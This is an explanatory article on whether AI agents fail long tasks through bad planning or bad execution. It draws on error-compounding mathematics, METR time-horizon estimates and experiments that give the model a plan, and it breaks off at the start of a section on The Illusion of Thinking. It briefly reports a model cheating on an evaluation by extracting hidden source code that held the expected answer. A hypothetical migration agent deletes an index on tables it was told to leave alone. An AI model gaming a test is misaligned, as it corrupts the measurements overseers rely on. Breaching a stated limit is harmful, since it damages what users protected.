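# Do AI Agents Fail at Long Tasks Because They Plan Badly or Because They Execute Badly?

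## Plans, execution and recovery in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It observes an environment, such as a computer terminal or a web page, chooses an action to take with a tool, sees the result and repeats until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. Agents now complete many short tasks reliably but still fail at many long ones. There are two main explanations. Agents may be unable to form a sound plan for a long task, or they may form a good enough plan but carry it out unreliably, because small errors accumulate or go unnoticed, or because the agent loses track of what it has already done.

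Whether agents fail at planning or at execution matters for judging what they could do if people misused them or lost control of them. An agent that fails at step forty of an attack may have started with a good plan. In that case the obstacle is reliability, which could improve without any advance in planning. Yet people who say that agents cannot carry out a dangerous project of many steps often mean that agents cannot plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that researchers have already mistaken failures of execution for a lack of reasoning or planning ability. They hypothesize that language models would keep making mistakes over a long task even if their planning and knowledge were perfect.

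### The loop and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds the output back to the model. The harness also determines which tools the model has, what it can store and when the run stops. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into steps with three parts: a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action and an observation (whatever the environment returns). The full record of a run is called its trajectory. In the paper's collection of 2,518 trajectories, the runs on software-engineering and terminal tasks average about 30 steps, and the longest reach 200.

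All of this has to pass through the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The model has no other record of what it has done unless the harness provides one, such as a file of notes. If the history outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or summarise it, and an instruction can be lost. A model can also overlook an instruction that is still in the window, which looks much the same from outside.

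A long-horizon task is one that needs many steps. A simple job does not become long-horizon because an agent keeps failing at one part and takes fifty actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions a particular agent takes. The paper separately measures how deeply a task nests its sub-goals and branches. A straight sequence has a depth of one, while "if A holds do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of three. A task can therefore be very long and hardly need planning, such as renaming two thousand files one by one, or be short and need a good deal of it.

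### What belongs to the plan and what to its execution

Plan formation means deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution means carrying out those steps and keeping track of the state reached so far. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that books flights. Its plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, apply any discounts, and choose a flight based on cost and travel time. To execute the plan, the agent has to look up each piece of information and combine it with what it already knows. An agent could plan correctly and still book the wrong flight because it mixed up two baggage allowances.

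Recovery means noticing that a step went wrong and getting back on course under the same plan, while replanning means changing the plan itself after new information. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, built a web agent in which these are separate operations. The model first writes a list of subgoals. It then attempts each one through clicks and other actions, and a checker judges whether the intended effect occurred. If it did not, the agent can recover by trying the same subgoal again. If repeated attempts fail, the agent replans, either by keeping the part of the plan that worked and proposing new subgoals from there, or by discarding the whole plan and writing another. Replanning takes planning skill, but the agent must also notice during execution that the plan no longer works. Replanning results should therefore be reported separately, since counting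 them as either planning or execution would bias the comparison.

"Recovery" also has a looser sense. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake but still solves the task, whether or not it noticed the mistake.

Memory failures are harder to classify. Tracking the state is part of carrying out a plan, so forgetting something is normally a failure of execution, unless it changes the plan.

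### One migration, five failures

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server and tells it at the start never to touch the tables that hold payments. A sound plan would be to back up the old database, check that the backup works, create the new tables, transfer the data, compare the two versions, switch the company's applications to the new database, and only then delete anything.

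In one run, the agent's plan has no backup step. Every command does what the agent intended until the transfer breaks off halfway and corrupts the data, and there is no backup to restore. This is a failure of plan formation, because typing the commands more carefully would not have helped. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the agent plans the right steps in the wrong order and deletes its backup before the transfer is complete.

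Now suppose the plan includes the backup, but the agent mistypes the command. That is an execution error, and it is usually easy to fix. The terminal prints an error message, and the agent recovers by reading it and retyping the command, without changing the plan.

It is much worse if the backup fails silently. Suppose the disk is full, and the backup command creates an empty file without showing an error. The agent assumes the backup worked and bases everything it does afterwards on that false belief. The agent did not cause the full disk, but it failed at recovery because it never checked the file. If the transfer then breaks off, the company has lost its data and has no copy, just as in the run where nobody planned a backup. Most scores for agents record only the outcome, so they do not show whether a step was missing or failed.

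In the fourth case, an agent two hundred steps into a task is removing unused indexes (structures that speed up database searches) and deletes one that belongs to the payments tables. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that proposes such a deletion after a user has put the payments schema off limits. The instruction may have dropped out of the context window, or the model may have overlooked it while it was still there. Either way, if the plan was to leave payments alone and a command violated it, the failure is one of execution. But if the agent lost the instruction before planning the cleanup, and so planned to cover every table in the database, then each command correctly carries out a bad plan. In that case the failure is one of plan formation, although a memory failure caused it.

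Finally, a colleague renames several columns while the transfer is under way. The agent's plan was sound when it wrote it, and its execution so far has been correct, but the plan no longer fits the schema, which is the layout of tables and columns. The agent needs to replan. It can fail by never checking the schema again and continuing with queries written for the old one. It can also fail by noticing the change but still retrying slight variations of commands that can no longer work.

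### When a planner could ignore execution

The separation of planner from executor is much older than language models. STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute, dates from 1971. It takes a formal description of each available action, which lists the conditions that must hold before the action and the statements about the world that the action makes true or false. It then searches for a sequence of actions that it can prove will reach the goal, with each action's conditions holding when its turn comes. If someone had described the migration in this form, "transfer the data" could have had the condition "a working backup exists", and STRIPS would not have accepted a plan without a backup.

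As Sinha and colleagues describe the symbolic tradition, formal plans of this kind "can be executed without issues". That is true inside the formal model, where every action has exactly the effects in its description, but the STRIPS group did not assume it was true for their robot, a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar and a television camera. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes a second program, PLANEX1, that managed execution, since actions might not achieve what they should and sensors might give wrong readings. For each point in a plan, PLANEX1 computed the minimum set of statements that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action it tested these sets, starting with the one for the finished task and working backwards. If the set for the finished task held, the robot was done. If an earlier one held, the robot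 carried out the step that followed it. If none held, PLANEX1 called STRIPS for a new plan.

Fikes traces what would happen if the robot had to push three boxes together with a partly wrong map. When it bumps into a box that is not on the map, it recovers by photographing the box, adding it to the map, and trying the same action again by a different route. It then finds that two of the boxes are already side by side and skips the step of pushing them together. When it reaches a door that should be open but is shut, STRIPS replans, producing a new plan that goes through two other doors. In the same year, *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) made the general point that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

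Researchers worried about execution before language models came along, but the source of the errors has changed. The robot's difficulties came from outside PLANEX1, from a bad map or a shut door, and PLANEX1 applied its procedure the same way every time. A language model can get an easy step wrong even when its plan is correct and the environment behaves as expected, because it generates each step afresh as text instead of running a fixed procedure. The checking has the same weakness. PLANEX1 tested the state of the world by formal proof, to the extent that its model was accurate, whereas in the web agent of Aghzal and colleagues a language model decides whether a subgoal has succeeded.

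Handing steps to ordinary software solves part of this problem. For example, a script can copy ten thousand rows without miscounting. But the agent still has to write the script correctly and run it against the right database. Sinha and colleagues also point out that some of the reasoning in a task is too fuzzy to turn into a tool.

### Where researchers draw the line differently

Researchers who label failures in real runs disagree about where planning ends and execution begins. The mistyped backup command is the clearest example. Rahman and colleagues class wrong parameters and bad syntax as action errors, which they describe as execution, and reserve planning errors for failures such as a flawed strategy or a skipped step. Wang and colleagues, whose HORIZON benchmark sorts failures into seven categories, treat an incorrect shell command as a planning error at the level of the single action,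 even where the overall plan was right. The same typo would therefore count as an execution error in one study and a planning error in the other.

The narrower use of "planning" is more informative for explaining what holds agents back. The agent in the example had already decided to make a backup, and a better planner could have made the same typo. The wider use has some merit, because choosing a command is also a decision about what to do next, and a bad decision can look like a bad plan.

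Errors other than typos are also hard to classify. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests planning ability in language-model agents, counts invalid tool choices as planning deficits, while Rahman and colleagues classify a wrong choice of tool as an action error. Under their scheme, an annotator could defend labeling the deleted payments index as either a planning error, because the agent ignored an explicit constraint, or a memory error, because it stopped applying a constraint from earlier in the run.

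What counts as execution also depends on how detailed the plan is. In the web study by Aghzal and colleagues, plans stop at subgoals such as filtering results by price, so execution includes many small decisions, such as which menu to open and which entry to click, that a more detailed plan would have settled in advance. Sinha and colleagues give the model a plan that names every item to look up, leaving it only the lookup and a running sum. Both groups could therefore report that execution is the weak point but be describing rather different weaknesses.

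Some agents may have no separate plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* distinguishes holistic planning, in which the model lays out the whole course of action, from step-wise planning, in which it decides one step at a time. HORIZON includes both. In its robot-arm tasks, the model writes a complete list of movements, which a simulator then performs, whereas its web agent picks each action as pages load. A researcher can inspect a complete list before anything happens, but a step-by-step agent may leave nothing to inspect except the reasoning it writes along the way. If such an agent never makes a backup, it may never have planned one, or it may have planned one at step three and lost track of it by step nine. The first is a planning failure and the second is an execution failure, but the trajectory may not show which one occurred.

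One way around the problem is to give the model a correct plan (a supplied plan), so that any remaining failures cannot come from a missing plan. But as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a realistic task may have several correct plans, so a model that departs from the supplied one is not necessarily wrong.

### Length in steps and length in hours

Researchers also measure an agent's progress by step accuracy and horizon length. Step accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly, regardless of earlier errors. If a model's running total is already wrong after step ten but it adds the next number properly, step eleven still counts as correct. Horizon length, a stricter measure, is the number of steps a model can complete without any error at a stated success rate, which Sinha and colleagues usually set at 50%. A mistake at step ten ends the count, even if the model would have corrected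 it at step twelve.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by a skilled human's working time rather than by steps, that it completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50% or 80%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to compare models released years apart. Only the finished task counts, so an agent can make mistakes and recover, but a time horizon cannot show whether failures came from bad plans or from bad execution. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's latest report, from June 2026, estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of between about 11 hours and more than 270, depending on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated, and METR considers none of the figures robust.

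## What the mathematics of compounding errors predicts

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 200-step task only about 13% of the time, even if its plan is sound and the last step is no harder than the first.

Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the horizon length, n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, a per-step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. The horizon becomes ten times longer with an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up on a test of single steps. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of tasks that agents complete can keep growing exponentially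 while gains on short tests shrink.

The formula applies to bad decisions as much as to typos. An agent that plans as it goes and chooses wrongly at one step in a hundred fails just as often as an agent that mistypes one command in a hundred. An exponential fall in success with task length suggests that errors are accumulating, but it doesn't show what kind of errors.

The derivation assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that every error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. In their own experiments, accuracy fell as a run went on, so a forecast from the first few steps would be too optimistic. If errors cluster in certain tasks, more runs finish without an error than p^n predicts. For example, an agent that makes no errors in 90% of its tasks and has a 10% chance of error per step in the rest also has an average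 step accuracy of 99%, but it completes about 90% of 69-step tasks instead of the predicted 50%.

### What recovery adds

Better error checking can let an agent complete longer tasks without any change in how it plans. If an agent has per-step accuracy p and catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with 99% accuracy that repairs 90% of its errors therefore performs like one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none, and its 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69.

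That calculation overestimates the horizon, because errors are not all equally likely to be repaired. Some are silent, like the empty backup file in the database migration, so the agent doesn't notice or repair them. If half of all errors are silent and the agent repairs 90% of the others, the horizon is only about 126 steps. Repairing all of the others would raise it only to 138.

### LeCun's argument that errors doom language models

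In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, used the same formula to argue that language models have a basic flaw. These models are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun reasoned that if e is the probability that the next token is wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n (*Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a talk he gave that July). On a 2024 slide, he concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (LeCun, 2024). He accepted that training could make e smaller, but in posts preserved on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he maintained that it could not eliminate the problem.

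Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an error rate of 1% per token would halve the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% about every 700. Language models now regularly write working programs of several thousand tokens, so either their error rate per token is extremely small or the argument's assumptions do not describe them.

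LeCun's main omission was that models can correct their mistakes. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can arrive at a wrong answer, notice and revise it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which (1 − e)^n does not allow. Agents also get information from outside the model, such as a failed test or an error message. LeCun's slide defines an error as a token that takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so his defenders could reply that a slip the model later corrects was never an error in his sense. That reading makes the formula compatible with correction, but e is then no longer the rate of visible mistakes, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence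 a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

In Miranda's alternative model, an agent is either on track or off track, and an off-track agent has some chance of recovering at every step. If an agent leaves the track at 1% of steps and returns with a 10% chance per step, its chance of being on track settles at about 91% instead of falling towards zero as the task gets longer. Whether this is realistic depends on whether the agent can fix its mistakes. It can rewrite a failing script many times, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

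LeCun also claimed that language models "can't plan their answer", so he held versions of both the planning and the execution explanations for failure on long tasks. The formula, however, supports only the claim that errors accumulate.

### Two agents with the same score

Two agents could each complete 60% of 51-step tasks for different reasons. One always has a sound plan but executes only 99% of steps correctly. The other executes every step correctly but forms a sound plan for only 60% of tasks. Their scores on a benchmark of 51-step tasks would not show this difference, but other tests could.

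| Test | Unreliable executor | Weak planner |
|---|---|---|
| One try at a 51-step task | 60% | 60% |
| One try at a 200-step task | 13% | 60% |
| Five independent tries at a 51-step task, at least one succeeds | 99% | 60% |
| One try at a 51-step task with a supplied plan | 60% | 100% |
| One try at a 51-step task with half as many errors per step | 77% | 60% |

Retrying helps the unreliable executor because its errors fall in different places each time, but it doesn't help the weak planner, which lacks a sound plan for the same 40% of tasks on every try. This difference matters when someone can try repeatedly, though an attacker who risks detection may not get five attempts.

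The weak planner's score stays at 60% on longer tasks only if those tasks are no harder to plan. If they are harder, its success also falls with length, and the two agents become harder to tell apart. Retries can be ambiguous too, because an agent that writes a new plan on each try, with a 60% chance that it is sound, would also reach 99% after five tries. And an agent that doesn't know how a particular piece of software works may fail the same task every time for a reason unrelated to planning. Giving both agents a correct plan produces a result that is easier to interpret, since only the weak planner improves. Researchers can also look for the first mistake that the agent never repaired. For the weak planner, that mistake is in the plan it made before the first command, even if the damage appears much later.

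### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the mathematics of compounding errors to METR's data, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of these minutes, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Each agent then has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

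Ord's rule predicts that the time horizon at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the horizon at 50%. The horizon at 99% should be about a seventieth of the horizon at 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), tested models on about 170 tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's rule predicts 19 minutes for the latter, and he judged the difference to be within the margin of error. His curve also fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, although he had not run a formal comparison.

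Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. This is consistent with the view that agents fail in execution, but a subtask can also be a decision about what to do next. The rate Ord estimated is closer to the rate of errors that agents failed to repair than to the rate of all errors. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing", so agents could make errors and repair them.

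People did better on METR's longest tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that implies about 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern, because the more skilled ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

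Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026 because of a new analysis of METR's data, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, with most around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. At 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, instead of 0.32 under a constant rate. Newer models had lower failure rates than older ones, but k hardly changed.

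The fit uses only the length of each task and whether the agent completed it, not the point at which a run went wrong. The falling failure rate in METR's data is therefore inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones, and doesn't show that agents become more dependable as they get further into a task. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that mixing tasks of unequal difficulty would produce a falling rate even if each task had a constant rate of its own. That could reconcile METR's data with the falling step accuracy that Sinha and colleagues observed within single runs.

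### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 for these curves, so the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. That matches the original paper, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter.

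Individual models vary around that figure. METR's estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). On the same older set of tasks, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, on the newer set, they were at least 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
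|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 9 min |

All four shares are below 0.32, so success falls more gradually with length than a constant failure rate predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 is the most extreme case. Its 50% horizon was about twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

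Some of that gap may come from the method. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, too few to fit the top and bottom of the range separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR moved to its larger set of tasks in January 2026, its 50% estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5's unusual pair of horizons to give it a lower k, closer to the human value, and was puzzled to find an ordinary one.

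METR suggested in its note that a more flexible curve would be better. Fithian fitted one to 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is evidence against a constant failure rate per minute, at least for short tasks. It may also help explain the table, because the 80% horizons of the first three models all fall in that range, where a small difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in horizon.

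The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. METR says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

### Horizons above 16 hours

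METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives that model's horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that METR has few very long tasks, and that their human completion times are more often guesses than measurements.

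The share of 0.19 for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore an upper limit. If its real 50% horizon were 30 hours, the share would be 0.10, close to that of Claude Opus 4.5. The model's curve could be much flatter than the table suggests.

Cheating also makes runs hard to score. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success would overstate the model's ability, but counting it as a failure would not show whether the model could have planned and carried out the task honestly.

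METR has since widened what it tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks relevant to AI research, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Accumulating errors are a poor explanation for the scoring result, because judging a single argument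 is a short task.

### Why a flatter curve does not single out planning

A flatter curve suggests that tasks differ in kind as well as in length. The weak planner is the extreme case, with a success rate of 60% at any length. A more realistic agent might have a sound plan for 85% of tasks and get 99% of steps right. Its success rate after n steps is 0.85 × 0.99^n, which gives a 50% horizon of about 53 steps and an 80% horizon of about 6. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.11, which is much closer to Claude Opus 4.5's ratio than the ratio under a constant failure rate is.

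But the 85% could reflect something other than planning. The curve would be identical if the agent always planned well but lacked essential knowledge in 15% of tasks, or if 15% of the tasks were broken. Differences in execution between tasks can also flatten the curve. If an agent always plans well but gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 95% in the other half, its 80% horizon is about 0.17 times its 50% horizon.

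Repeated runs confirm that success depends heavily on the particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, only about 3% would give the same result all six times. GPT-5 was therefore more like the weak planner than the unreliable executor in this respect, but these results do not show whether it lacked a plan for the tasks it always failed or lacked something else.

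A steep curve would not rule out bad planning as the cause either. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could work on them in parallel. Long tasks like debugging give an agent more chances to make execution errors, but they also require more replanning, so success could fall with length for either reason. The published version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use, but the curves alone can't establish that explanation.

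In real work, too, agents' success depends on both the length and the type of task. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 update on how its own researchers use agents, estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over time, doubling the length should have cut success from 46% to about 21%. The type of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Both are far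 below the three hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tidier tasks. Messier work may require better plans, but it may also require more background knowledge or produce errors that are harder to notice.

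## Experiments that hand the model the plan

If a model receives a correct plan and all the knowledge it needs, any mistakes it still makes must be execution mistakes. This is true only to the extent that the plan is complete, because the model still has to plan whatever the plan leaves undecided.

### A dictionary and a running sum

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published a task that leaves the model nothing to decide. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a random whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the experimenters send one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The experimenters therefore provide both the plan, which is the sequence of words, and the necessary knowledge, which is in the dictionary.

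In the paper's sample dictionary, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64. If the experimenters send these words in that order, the correct replies are 88, then 57 (88 − 31), then −7 (57 − 64). Suppose the model replies 67 on the second turn and 3 on the third. The third total is wrong, but the model subtracted 64 from 67 correctly, so the third step still counts as correct for step accuracy. Task accuracy requires every step to be right, so by that measure the run failed on the second turn.

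The experimenters gave this task to four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate was constant, it made a mistake about once every 22 turns.

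Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though the task required no knowledge beyond the dictionary and most of the smaller models were already almost perfect on the first step. Size therefore seems to improve reliability as well as knowledge. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits that average out errors. But in their experiments, taking the most common of several answers from a smaller model improved accuracy only slightly.

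Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to do the lookup, so the main difficulty was keeping track of the state while doing something else. Writing the state down may help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, an October 2026 follow-up on the same Qwen3 sizes, contrasts its own results with a test by Pai and Xian in which a model makes 196 tool calls that depend on one another. The follow-up reports that Pai and Xian's model lost count of the rounds when the count was only implicit, but not when a counter was written out in the text.

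A few of the errors were in formatting rather than arithmetic. Qwen3-8B in particular tended to write something like "39 + 51 = 90" when the rules allowed only the total, which the experimenters counted as an error. They estimate that format problems affected roughly a tenth of samples for most models, too few to explain the decline.

### Planting errors in the history

Step accuracy also fell as a run went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. The cause might have been the growing length of the context or the model's reaction to its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's past replies. In one version every reply was correct, and in others they replaced a chosen share with wrong totals in the same format. They then measured step accuracy at turn 100. A planted error does not automatically make the next reply wrong, because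 the score depends only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly.

Task length and earlier errors both reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This drop was smaller in larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But the accuracy of these three also fell as the share of planted errors in their history rose, and greater size did not prevent this. The experimenters call this tendency to make more errors after earlier ones self-conditioning.

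Their proposed explanation is that training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including bad ones. If that is right, an early mistake ends an error-free run and also makes later mistakes more likely, contrary to the horizon formula's assumption that errors are independent.

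With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. The experiment does not show why. One reason may be that these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another may be that the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma3, a non-thinking model, was still less accurate after a wrong history when prompted to reason step by step. That result is harder to interpret because the experimenters had to generate the flawed reasoning with a program to make it match the planted answers.

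A Gemma3 model also stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent migrating a database can't safely forget an instruction from its first turn. When models were asked to check their earlier work, Gemma3 did better at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

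Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. The same researchers examined labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and found that the agent had fallen into repeated mistakes in roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require tools). Nobody had planted errors in those runs, so the repetition could have another cause, such as a misunderstanding that persisted from the start. In some cases, earlier execution errors had also made the plan too long or illogical, so fixing the plan alone would not have fixed the underlying problem.

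### How many steps fit in one reply

Agents often have to do a good deal of work between observations. To measure how much a model can do in one turn, Sinha and colleagues sent many words in a single message and searched for the largest number of words whose values the model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested got past about six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100.

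| Model (2025 results) | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

The figures are approximate because the experimenters ran only 20 to 50 samples per frontier model. Addition is also unusually convenient, since a model could in principle add parts of the list in parallel. As a check, the experimenters had models multiply chains of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, and found a similar gap between models with and without written reasoning.

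All four models are now old, but newer ones still do worse as the number of stages grows, at least on a harder kind of task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which each mechanical event has to lead to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, a coding harness. These results don't isolate execution as the dictionary task does, because a longer chain of events may also need a better plan.

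### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sinha and colleagues wrote partly in response to a controversy that began three months earlier with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple. The Apple researchers tested thinking models on puzzles and reported that accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. They concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

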